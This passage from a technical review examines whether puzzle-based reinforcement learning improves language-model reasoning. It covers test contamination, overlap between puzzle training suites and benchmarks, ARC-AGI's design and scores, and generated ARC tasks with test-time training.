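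The prompt also affects recall. When the researchers put the partial MATH500 questions into Qwen's chat format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2 percent of them instead of 53.6. Its score on whole questions also fell, from 72.2 to 50.6 percent. A model that starts training in a poorly suited format can therefore recover memorized material as well as reasoning ability.

### Which puzzle results are exposed

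The mathematics gains in *SynLogic* may partly reflect memorized test questions, because Qwen2.5-7B, one of its starting models, shows signs of having memorized questions from MATH500, AIME 2024 and the 83-question AMC set. The smaller model's large gain on the AMC is especially doubtful, since its base model could complete the text of a third of those questions. Yang and colleagues' grid, in which training on any kind of task raised mathematics scores, also used MATH500 and a Qwen3 base model.

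Contamination would explain why the Qwen mathematics model that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested had gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but 0.1 on AIME 2025. Adding puzzles to ByteDance's large model raised its AIME 2025 score slightly more than its AIME 2024 score, so memory of the older test is a less likely explanation for that model's gains. The OLMo 3 experiment used AIME 2025, but OLMo 3 came out about nine months after that competition, so the date alone doesn't rule out contamination. The training data is published, so anyone can search it for the questions.

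### Random rewards on fresh arithmetic

If random rewards help Qwen only by making it recall memorized answers, they should not help on unpublished problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* introduced RandomCalculation, a program that generates expressions of up to 20 steps from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, with 300 more of each held back for testing.

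The answers run to many decimal places, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost never pay out. The reward for a correct calculation instead falls gradually with the error. If the model answers a and the true value is b, then, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

An answer of 100.5 in place of 100 earns about 0.75.

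With this reward, the model improved steadily and outperformed the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers made training unstable and produced small gains at most on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step problems. Inverting the reward made performance collapse. The researchers conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains from useless rewards on MATH500.

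The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because MATH500 and RandomCalculation differ in more than contamination. A model can gain on MATH500 by presenting its answers better or choosing a better method. Neither helps much with long decimal arithmetic, so random rewards might fail there even if they worked on MATH500 by eliciting reasoning. Mao and colleagues' OLMo 2 model also improved on fresh arithmetic with random rewards.

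*Spurious Rewards Paradox* provides the best evidence for memory, but also some evidence that memory is not a complete explanation. The researchers tracked perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with useless rewards. As training on wrong answers went on, the perplexity of the correct answers to MATH500 questions fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose.

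The researchers then copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the correct answers. They traced the recall to layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons there raised or lowered scores on contaminated tests. Because the researchers changed the neurons directly instead of only observing a correlation, this is good evidence that recall contributes to the gain.

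The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaked questions, because it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, even if training only fixed the method or the presentation. It also treats Minerva as contaminated because its score rose sharply under useless rewards. But Qwen models could complete almost none of Minerva's questions, which suggests that something besides memory contributed to the gain. On LiveMathBench, correct, wrong and random rewards all produced small gains on the same questions, which the researchers attribute to better formatting and elicitation.

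### Puzzle suites that train on the test's puzzle types

A model tested on a puzzle benchmark may have practised the same type of puzzle thousands of times, even when the generator guarantees that no test puzzle appears in the training set. SynLogic, Enigmata and Reasoning Gym all include Sudoku, zebra puzzles, and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. A model trained on any of these suites has therefore practised for ZebraLogic, a benchmark made of zebra puzzles.

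| Training suite | Test reported | Types in both |
|---|---|---|
| SynLogic | BBEH | Buggy Tables, Web of Lies, Word Sorting |
| SynLogic | KOR-Bench | ciphers, newly defined operations |
| Enigmata | KOR-Bench | Sudoku, Campsite, Skyscraper |
| Reasoning Gym | GSM8K | new versions of GSM8K word problems |

The *SynLogic* paper lists BBH, BBEH and KOR-Bench as sources of its puzzle types, and its zebra puzzles come directly from existing ZebraLogic data. At least eight of BBEH's 23 tasks appear in the SynLogic suite under nearly the same names. The researchers checked that no generated puzzle was identical to a test question, which rules out memorized answers but not practice on the same types of puzzle.

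Adding puzzles to mathematics and programming training helped the larger model far more on BBEH and KOR-Bench, which share puzzle types with the training data, than on science or AIME. The larger gains may therefore partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. Even with that practice, the smaller puzzle-trained model scored only 8.0 percent on BBEH, below the 12.4 percent of Alibaba's instruction-trained version.

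*Enigmata* labels KOR-Bench out-of-domain, even though the two share grid puzzles. Six of Enigmata's 36 puzzle types draw on existing datasets instead of a generator. The researchers kept training and test puzzles apart, but that doesn't exclude test puzzles a model had already read during pretraining. For example, the version of the Enigmata test that *SAT-RL* uses includes 60 problems from FOLIO, a published set of logic questions.

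Overlap also weakens two results from earlier sections. Enigmata includes knights and knaves, so unless the researchers removed that type, some of the gain on knights and knaves after Enigmata training in Yang and colleagues' grid is from direct practice. This makes the gain weaker evidence that varied puzzles help with other puzzles. Wu and colleagues found a large gain on KOR-Bench's newly defined operations after SynLogic training with correct rewards, but much of it probably came from SynLogic's own puzzles of that kind.

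Reasoning Gym can't rule out memorisation for every type of puzzle, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that it removes this concern because no two generated puzzles are identical. A 4×4 Sudoku, one of the suite's games, has only 288 possible completed grids, few enough for a model to memorise. Another of the suite's generators rewrites GSM8K word problems with new details, and the researchers used GSM8K to test models trained on generated mathematics. The resemblance between training and test problems hardly mattered here, since the scores rose by only half a point.

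A simple remedy is to report the score on each puzzle type separately and base any claim of transfer on the types missing from the training suite. Names alone don't reliably show which types are missing, since Web of Lies and knights and knaves require nearly the same deductions.

### Newer, generated and hidden tests

Questions written after a model's training data was collected can't be in that data. This makes a new competition the best available check on mathematics gains, but each one supplies few questions and is soon out of date. Even a large archive can contain few questions that are new enough. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles that people had posted on a puzzle forum since 2014. Only 254, about 1 percent, were newer than the training data of six of the nine models tested. A score of 75 percent on 254 puzzles has a standard error of nearly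 3 points, so these puzzles could reveal only a large effect of contamination.

A model may score lower on newer questions because it saw the older ones in training, or simply because the newer ones are harder. If scores drop much more for models that could have seen the older questions than for models that couldn't, memorization is the more likely reason.

A program can generate an unlimited supply of new test questions, but only of kinds it can also check. Models can't have memorised the answers to RandomCalculation's questions, but long arithmetic is a poor substitute for competition problems that require insight. Generated tests also use a fixed set of puzzle types, which developers can train models on. Changing the rules makes that training less useful, for example by replacing Sudoku's square blocks with irregular regions. Reasoning models do worse on such variants than on the standard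 puzzles, although the variants may also be harder.

Organisations can also keep the questions secret, as Scale AI does with EnigmaEval, a set of 1,184 puzzles from eight sources. Secrecy doesn't remove copies that were already circulating when the organisation collected the questions. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

A hidden test offers much less protection if it closely resembles public data. For example, if a test uses a thousand secret five-person knights and knaves puzzles, no model can have memorised the answers, but any developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. A high score would then show that the model can solve new puzzles of a type it has practised, which is the nearest kind of transfer. To test for broader transfer, the hidden questions have to follow rules that the public ones don't reveal.

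Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* also hides the type of puzzle. Models must find the best move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, which Epoch AI doesn't name so that developers can't prepare for it. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging what the test measures or how close it is to a model's training. ARC-AGI has public tasks that show developers the format and hidden ones for scoring, and there are signs that frontier models have been trained on ARC data (see "Training on generated ARC puzzles").

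## What ARC-AGI tests, and how puzzle-trained models score on it

ARC-AGI grew out of an argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) that a high score at one task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can raise the score with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have used general intelligence to learn it, since nobody is born knowing chess. A chess program may play well because of enormous amounts of practice or rules that its programmers wrote, and neither makes it better at learning anything else.

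Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The definition takes account of the range of tasks, how far the system has to generalise beyond what it has seen, how much it knew at the start, and how much experience it had. If two systems start with the same knowledge and come to solve a kind of puzzle equally well, one after three examples and the other after 20,000, the first has shown more intelligence. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallised intelligence, what a person has already learned, and fluid intelligence, the ability to handle something new.

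In Chollet's terms, a puzzle generator makes it very easy to train skill. A model that goes from 1 to 67 percent on eight-person knights and knaves puzzles after thousands of training steps has had a lot of practice. To find out whether it also became better at learning, researchers need a test with a new problem each time.

### A small ARC task

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence. A task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to one or more test grids. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten colours, which language models usually receive as digits. Here is an invented task, much smaller than most, in which 0 is the background:

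| Example 1 input | Example 1 output | Example 2 input | Example 2 output | Test input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 7 6 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 |
| 0 0 0 | 2 3 0 | 0 0 1 | 4 0 1 | 0 8 0 | 7 8 0 |

The first example fits at least two rules. The coloured cells may fall to the bottom, or the bottom row may just list the colour in each column. The second example rules out the second of these, because two cells end up stacked in the right-hand column. So the cells fall until something stops them, and in the test grid the 6 lands on the 8.

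ARC-AGI tasks are meant to rely only on what their designers call core knowledge, meaning ideas that people have without special schooling. These include knowing that objects persist and that agents have goals, how to count, and what makes shapes symmetrical or connected. Solving a task requires no language or facts about the world.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the benchmark, counts an answer as correct only if the grid is the right size and every cell is the right colour. Some teams also track the share of correct cells, but a solver can get many cells right without understanding the task. In the task above, an empty grid gets six of the nine cells right. Exact scoring also makes a blind guess very unlikely to succeed, because there are a billion ways to fill a 3×3 grid with ten colours, compared with 1,000 possible answers to an AIME question.

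A solver can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. For example, a rule that works only on grids with three rows would pass the test above. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore checks whether solvers can apply the rule they inferred to closely related cases.

### Public and hidden tasks

Both versions of the benchmark have public tasks and hidden ones:

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Purpose |
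|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Training systems and showing the format |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | Testing commercial models |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | Final ranking in competitions |

The semi-private set exists because testing a commercial model exposes the tasks to its developer. Competition entries run offline in a sealed environment, which keeps entrants from seeing the private tasks.

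A little information about the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 may have leaked through repeated scoring. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 tasks, and that entrants received roughly 10,000 scores on them. Someone who changes a program and sees its score rise has learned something about the private tasks. The public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 have also generally proved easier than the private ones, so scores on the two sets aren't interchangeable.

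### What changed in ARC-AGI-2

A bigger weakness of the first version was that brute force worked on much of it. The best entry in the 2020 competition solved 20 percent of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49 percent. Most of the successful entries searched through large numbers of candidate programs. Nearly half the benchmark may therefore test computing power rather than the abstraction it was meant to test.

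ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids and the core knowledge but makes the rules harder to find by search. Its grids are generally larger and contain more objects, and its tasks combine ideas in several ways:

- Several rules apply at once. In one task, the solver crops the grid to a frame, resizes the shapes and fits them into matching holes.
- Each step depends on the one before, as when the position of one object determines where the next one goes.
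- The context changes the rule. For example, the colour of a shape's outline might decide whether it belongs on the left or the right.
- The task defines its own symbols. In one, a key made of rectangles with holes tells the solver which colour to give shapes with the same number of holes.

Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people. At least two people solved each task in the final evaluation sets, but participants solved only 66 percent of the test grids they tried. They took 2.7 minutes per task on average. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the time at about 5 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

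The participants also described their backgrounds, including how good they were at puzzles, and none of their answers had a clear relationship with how well they did. Self-assessment is a crude measure, but if skill at ordinary puzzles gave people a big advantage on ARC, it would probably have shown up in these results.

AI systems that did well on the first version did poorly on the second. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting scored 53.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The program that won the 2024 competition scored 56.0 and 2.5 percent. Chollet and colleagues generally don't treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5 percent as meaningful, because a system can reach them through accidental pattern matches. The second version is also harder for people, so the drop doesn't show that the systems had learned only the quirks of the first. It does show that scoring over 50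 percent on the first version didn't guarantee a meaningful score on the second, even though the tasks have the same format and assume the same prior knowledge.

### How well ARC suits the question of transfer

ARC is an attractive test of puzzle training because each task has its own rule, which practice at Sudoku doesn't teach, and a program can check the answer exactly. Training can raise mathematics scores by helping a model recall material it has already read. Recall helps less on a new ARC task, although models may well have read the public tasks and discussions of them.

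ARC tests a different kind of reasoning from most puzzle suites, though. In Sudoku or a knights and knaves puzzle, the solver is given the rules and works out what follows from them, whereas in ARC the solver has to infer the rule from examples of its results. A model could become much better at the first kind of reasoning without improving at the second. Competition mathematics mostly requires the first kind, so a failure on ARC wouldn't disprove a gain on AIME. A clear gain on ARC would be impressive, because the model would have improved at a kind of reasoning it had hardly practised in training.

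The text format of the grids is another obstacle. A person looking at a grid sees at once that two cells touch vertically, but when the grid is written out as text, a row of digits separates them. Stojanovski and colleagues found that visual and spatial tasks in text form were among the hardest in their suite, even for strong models. A small model may therefore fail an ARC task because it misreads the grid, before it tries to infer a rule.

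*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a broader objection, that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. If so, training on ARC's public tasks is ordinary practice, and a higher score on the hidden tasks mostly shows transfer to very similar puzzles. Either way, showing transfer from other puzzles to ARC requires a model trained on puzzles but not on ARC tasks.

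### Puzzle training without ARC tasks

Two of the studies in earlier sections ran this test. Stojanovski and colleagues used the ARC-type tasks in their suite, which include a one-row version where a typical rule is to shift everything three cells to the left. Their untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 6.5 percent. The copy trained on algebra scored 4.2 percent, and the copy trained on games scored 4.3 percent.

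These falls are probably noise. The paper doesn't give the number of ARC-type problems, but its tests within a single category used 50. On 50 problems, a score of 6.5 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the larger fall, 2.3 points, is about one problem. The researchers averaged three runs, which removes only part of that error. If the scores came from one attempt per problem, and the two models' answers weren't compared problem by problem, a 2.3-point fall would need about 750 problems to reach two standard errors. The fact that both copies fell adds little evidence of a real decline, because both are compared with the same untrained score, and both would appear to fall if that score was high by luck.

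The test can still rule out a large benefit, unless the model had too few tokens to answer. Games training raised the same model's algebra score by 21.8 points, and an effect near that size would have been visible on ARC. But a sample training configuration in the paper limits answers to 2,048 tokens, and a full 30×30 grid has 900 cells, each of which takes one or two tokens to write. If the same limit applied in the test, the model could not have completed large grids, however well it reasoned.

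The runs in which Liu, Wu and colleagues compared puzzles with AIME problems are more informative, because they also tested each model on ARC-AGI-1. They probably used the 400 public evaluation tasks, with one attempt per test grid, because those tasks contain 419 test grids and every ARC percentage they report matches a whole number of correct grids out of 419. The table shows the ARC scores after 240 training steps as counts. The mathematics figures are averages over five tests.

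| Training | Correct ARC grids | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6 | 1.4 | 17.1 |
| Enigmata puzzles alone | 7 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| The study's own 953 puzzle types alone | 13 | 3.1 | 28.4 |
| AIME problems alone | 16 | 3.8 | 32.6 |
| AIME problems and the 953 types | 8 | 1.9 | 38.0 |
| The same with ARC tasks added | 47 | 11.2 | 28.9 |

Training on Enigmata's puzzles raised the mathematics average by 11 points but added only one solved grid on ARC. Training on the study's own puzzles added seven, raising the total from 6 to 13. The likelihood of a gain that large arising by chance depends on how many grids both models solved, which the paper doesn't report. If the trained model solved all six of the base model's grids, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2 percent of the time. If it solved none of those six, the figure would be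 about 17 percent.

Even if the gain is real, it isn't specific to puzzles, because training on AIME problems alone did at least as well. This was true both here and at the two earlier checkpoints, where AIME training led to 16 and 22 correct grids, against 16 and 21 for puzzle training. Either kind of training could have taught the base model to present a grid properly.

Training on the puzzles and the AIME problems together gave the best mathematics average in the table, but half as many correct ARC grids as training on the AIME problems alone. The combined run also had fewer correct grids at both earlier checkpoints, with 8 against 16 and 12 against 22. All three comparisons come from the same pair of runs, so they aren't independent evidence that puzzles do harm. But it is hard to see any sign in them of a general improvement in reasoning that helps with both mathematics and ARC. Only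 training directly on ARC tasks clearly raised the ARC score.

The finished reasoning version of the same model started higher, with 32 correct grids. It solved 33 after training on the 953 types, but only 16 after training on the original 400. If the two sets of solved grids didn't overlap, the drop from 32 to 16 would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, and less often if they did. So puzzle training can apparently hurt ARC performance, although one run isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

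All of these scores are very low. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a network with 76,000 parameters that solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without training on any other puzzles. For each puzzle, the network starts from scratch and adjusts its weights to find the most compact description of the given grids, then uses that description to produce the missing grid. Its designers built it for ARC, while the language model has to work with grids written as rows of digits, so the network's higher score doesn't show that it reasons better. But a puzzle-trained language model that scores 3 percent is still far below what a system can reach with no earlier training.

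### Puzzle training with ARC tasks in the mix

*Enigmata* reports a much higher score, 32.8 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and its abstract presents this as a success of the puzzle suite. But the researchers trained on the public ARC tasks as well as their own puzzles. They included ARC solutions in the imitation data because they found ARC too difficult to learn otherwise, and they used the public training sets of both ARC-AGI versions again during reinforcement learning. The table compares the model at each training stage with two other reasoning models of the same size.

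| Model, all 32 billion parameters | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | Enigmata's puzzle test (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, instruction-trained | 6.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 16.6 |
| The same after imitation | 8.4 | 0.0 | 46.6 | 62.0 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 0.6 | 62.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 31.1 | 72.0 |
| QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model | 7.0 | 0.0 | 43.8 | 69.2 |

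Reasoning training by itself did little for ARC scores in the last two rows. Both models score around 70 percent on AIME and do far better than the instruction-trained model on Enigmata's puzzles, yet they are within 2 points of it on ARC-AGI-1. Imitation training nearly quadrupled the Enigmata model's score on the puzzle test but added only 2.4 points on ARC. Nearly all of its ARC improvement came during reinforcement learning, which included ARC tasks.

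DeepSeek-R1, whose puzzle solutions the model was trained to imitate, scored 17.8 percent on ARC-AGI-1. The trained model scored 15 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on ARC but 19 points lower on AIME. The higher ARC score looks like the kind of skill Chollet described, which comes from large amounts of training data rather than an ability to generalize.

The ARC-AGI-2 score of 0.6 percent needs no explanation because it is far below 5 percent, the level at which scores become meaningful. The researchers averaged four attempts per problem, so if they used the 120 public evaluation tasks, the score amounts to about three correct answers in 480 attempts.

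The best evidence on whether the ordinary puzzles contributed to the 32.8 percent comes from a two-stage version of the training, in which the model practised first on ARC and AIME problems and then on a mixture that included the puzzles. The paper shows the scores after the first stage only on a graph. Its text describes a small amount of puzzle training as preserving what the model learned in the first stage, and a large amount as causing the model to forget. Neither description suggests that the puzzles raised the ARC score.

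Another of the paper's comparisons seems to show transfer from other puzzles to ARC, but it may mostly reflect practice on ARC itself. When the researchers left Countdown, Minesweeper and Light Up out of the imitation data, the final ARC-AGI-1 score was 22.7 percent, against 34.5 percent with the full data. In the two-stage version, it was 27.5 percent against 33.4. If the three unrelated puzzles caused the whole difference, they added 6 to 12 points, which would be the strongest evidence of transfer in this section. However, the paper also calls ARC an unseen task when it discusses the models trained on the smaller set, so that set may have lacked the ARC solutions too.

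A habit that helps in one subject can also work poorly in another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better at mathematics when it wrote Python code. The Enigmata model's ARC answers were right 12.5 percent of the time with code and 35.7 percent without. Only about one in twenty answers contained code, and the model may have used code on the harder tasks, but these results give no evidence that writing code helps with ARC puzzles.

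Like Enigmata's, other popular training sets include ARC puzzles. *SynLogic* has ARC-AGI among its 35 puzzle types, as one of only two that draw on existing data, and Cheng and colleagues put the whole public training set of ARC-AGI-1 into Guru. An ARC score from a model trained on either full collection would therefore reflect practice on ARC. The section "Training on generated ARC puzzles" covers how much such practice can raise scores.

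### Scores of general models

General-purpose models now do far better than any of these. The breakthrough came in late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88 percent at an estimated $20,000 per task. By September 2026, *PotARCin* had described ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated.

On the second version, no system in the May 2025 comparison by Chollet and colleagues scored above 3.0 percent, but the best entry in that year's competition reached 24 percent on the private set, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Competition entries have to solve 240 tasks in 12 hours, or three minutes per task, on four modest graphics processors, so commercial models with much larger budgets could score higher. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost per task for this reason.

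None of these results can settle whether training on puzzles improves reasoning elsewhere, because the developers of the leading models don't disclose all their training data. Even when the test tasks are hidden, outsiders can't tell whether a model was trained on logic puzzles, ARC's public tasks, generated imitations of those tasks, or all three.

Spending also affects the scores. The o3 preview gained 12 points, reaching 88 percent, when its budget per task rose a hundredfold. That gain is larger than any effect of training on puzzles without ARC tasks in the controlled runs above. The released version of o3 scored 53 percent on the same set at its medium setting, and at least part of the gap between the two versions comes from spending rather than training data.

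ByteDance could run a better test by comparing the ARC scores of its two versions of Seed1.5-Thinking, one trained with Enigmata puzzles and one without. *Enigmata* gives mathematics and science scores for both, but no ARC scores.

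## Training on generated ARC puzzles

In the controlled runs, training on ARC tasks clearly raised ARC scores, while training on ordinary logic puzzles barely raised them. ARC-AGI-2 has only 1,000 public training tasks, so competition teams write programs that generate thousands of similar ones. Many also train their models again during the test, on the examples that come with each new task.

### How a program makes an ARC task

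In one invented task, coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid. A generator for this task would pick a grid size, scatter coloured cells at random, and let them drop to compute the output. A few runs would give the demonstration pairs (the solved examples that show the rule), and one more would give the test.

The re-arc dataset has generators like this for the training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes it as an unlimited supply of new instances of known rules. Having only known rules is a serious limit for ARC, since every hidden task has its own rule. The BARC project had a language model write new generators, using existing ones as seeds. Its developers trained two kinds of model on the resulting puzzles, one that writes a program for the rule and one that outputs the answer grid directly.

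NVARC, the entry that won the 2025 competition, used the same idea on a larger scale. NVIDIA says the team worked in stages, breaking puzzles down into concepts and using progressively stronger open-weight models to generate new puzzles. The team trained its main model on 3.26 million augmented samples, which include altered copies of the same puzzles, so the number of distinct rules is smaller.

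Even a count of distinct programs can overstate the variety. Nguyen and Trinh built a collection of rules without a language model, by assembling short programs from a fixed set of operations. No two of their 89,600 candidates had the same code, but nearly 40 percent did the same thing as another candidate on the researchers' trial grids, in most cases after allowing for rotation or reflection.

A generated task is also of little use if its examples fit several rules. Nguyen and Trinh therefore compared each rule with its closest competing rules, and kept a task only if every competing rule gave the wrong output for at least two of the six input–output pairs. They also ran 12 crude solvers, such as one that copies the output of an earlier example, and rejected any task that any of them could solve. They ended up with 12,000 rules and 95,993 tasks.

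### Test-time training, step by step

Test-time training updates a model's weights on the demonstration pairs of the task it is about to solve. The details vary between teams, but a typical version works like this:

1. The program holds back one demonstration pair and turns it into a practice question, with the other pairs as its examples. It repeats this for every pair, so the falling-cells task, which has two pairs, gives two practice questions.
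2. It then makes altered copies. Rotations and reflections give eight versions of each question, or 16 in all, and swapping colours gives many more. Every grid in a question changes in the same way, so the question still has a consistent rule. After a quarter-turn clockwise, for instance, the cells fall to the left.
3. The model trains on these questions, with the held-back outputs as the right answers.
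4. The trained model proposes answers to the real test grid, and the program chooses two to submit, the number that the competition allows.
5. The program restores the original weights and starts again on the next task.

The answer to the test grid plays no part in this, so the procedure is legitimate under the rules.

Retraining billions of weights for every task would be too slow. NVARC uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds a correction built from two narrow matrices:

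new W = W + BA

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million weights. NVARC uses a rank of 256, so B has 256 columns and A has 256 rows, and together they contain about 1 million weights. Test-time training changes only the weights in A and B, and discarding them restores the original model.

How a system chooses its answers also matters. The ARChitects, the team whose 2024 design NVARC followed, had their model write a grid one token at a time and followed every continuation until its probability dropped below a cutoff. A faster search later let them lower the cutoff from 17 percent to 7. This raised the maximum number of complete grids that could pass from 5 to 14, since the probabilities of all possible grids add up to 100 percent. The system then ranked the candidates by the probabilities the model gave them across several orientations of the task. For the 2025 competition,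 the team switched to a masked-diffusion model, which fills in hidden cells instead of writing the grid in order, and came second.

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learns the rule through test-time training or just gets used to writing grids. Its accuracy rose from 2 percent to 8 percent with light training and 10 percent with heavy training, but stayed at 2 percent when they replaced the demonstration outputs with wrong ones. That is what one would expect if the model learns the rule, but the test had only 40 tasks and one run, so the rise was from about one task to four. If the trained model gained three tasks and lost none, chance would produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time.

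### Learning from answers instead of rewards

Most of this training is supervised, unlike RLVR. It uses the correct output grid and makes the model more likely to produce it. The difference matters most on tasks the model never solves, where supervised training still provides a learning signal and GRPO provides none.

NVARC's success is therefore no evidence about reinforcement learning on puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh describe two steps, training on generated puzzles and then on each test task, and neither uses rewards. NVIDIA lists a reinforcement learning library among the team's tools, so rewards may still have had some role in the project.

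Nguyen and Trinh used a method between the two to train a reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B. They had the model solve ARC tasks, checked its final grids with a program, and trained it to imitate 1,036 of its own correct solutions. The check is the same as in RLVR, but their method discards wrong attempts instead of training the model to avoid them.

### From 24 to 91 percent

The table shows the leading entries of 2025, the winner of 2026, and the results Nguyen and Trinh obtained with three open models under the competition's time and hardware limits.

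| System | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | Hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| MindsAI, third in 2025 | 12.64 | Private |
| The ARChitects, second in 2025 | 16.53 | Private |
| NVARC, winner in 2025 | 24.03 | Private |
| NVARC's released model, trained further | 33.06 | Semi-private |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.03 | Semi-private |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 56.67 | Semi-private |
| Yi-Chia Chen, winner in 2026 | 91.25 | Private |

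The 2025 scores come from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' report on the competition. The top three teams all used test-time training or combined several models, and NVARC's entry cost about 20 cents per task to run.

The organisers announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Chen competed under the name Fields Model and that four teams passed 85 percent, the threshold for a bonus prize. The research group Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives Chen's score and adds that it came from the hidden part of the test. Neither account describes Chen's data or how the system works, and the score alone doesn't show whether generated puzzles played a part. Others can check once the solution is published, which the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2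 Competition* require of prize-winners.

Experiments by Nguyen and Trinh give some idea of how scores could rise so much in a year. They first trained NVARC's released model further on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks, which raised its average score on the semi-private tasks from 28.96 to 31.72 percent. Better scheduling across the competition's four graphics processors then raised the average to 33.06 percent.

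Adding the researchers' own generated tasks didn't raise the score. A version of the model trained on the real tasks and all 95,993 generated ones scored 28.61 percent. Repeated runs of the same set-up typically differ by about 2 points, so the result doesn't show that the generated tasks did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

NVARC's model had already learned from millions of generated tasks, so the experiment shows only that adding a further batch of a different kind did not help. The new tasks also differed from the benchmark. In the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the output has the same dimensions as the input in 70 percent of pairs, compared with 10 percent in the new tasks. The new tasks' inputs were also about twice as large.

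General reasoning models did better than the ARC specialist. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 26.81 to 44.03 percent, mostly because of how the researchers ran it. They gave every test grid one long attempt before giving any grid a second. They also had the model write a program after each answer and checked that program against the demonstrations. ARC Prize had measured the same model at 42.4 percent without a time limit, before this training. The larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 56.67 percent after the researchers removed some of its components to fit it into memory.

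So an open model that learned to reason on other material could beat the 2025 winner within a year, on the same hardware. Such models may have contributed as much to Chen's 91.25 percent as any ARC training did, though that is a guess. Commercial models, which don't face the hardware limit, score slightly higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 93.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

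### Small networks that do nothing else

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), an ARC system that won the 2025 prize for the best paper, has only 7 million parameters and no language ability. It keeps a current answer and a separate set of working values. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the working values several times using the question and the current answer, then uses them to revise the answer.

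| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20 | 4 |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* | – | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Vakde's transformer | – | 44 | 7 |
| Vision ARC | – | 60.4 | – |
| A model reported by Faisal | 76 million | – | 35.69 |

CompressARC, the network from *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, starts afresh on every puzzle. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) improves on TRM with a similar amount of training. Both use the ARC tasks and ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treats the grids as images, and its Vision ARC model learns only from ARC data before test-time training. The 76-million-parameter model's score comes from the 2026 competition's public leaderboard. Faisal reports that its developers trained it from scratch but doesn't say what data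 they used.

The cheapest of these systems is so specialised that it has to be trained on a new puzzle's demonstrations before it can solve that puzzle. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learns from both the public training puzzles and the demonstrations of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle has its own learned label, which the network uses to determine which rule applies.

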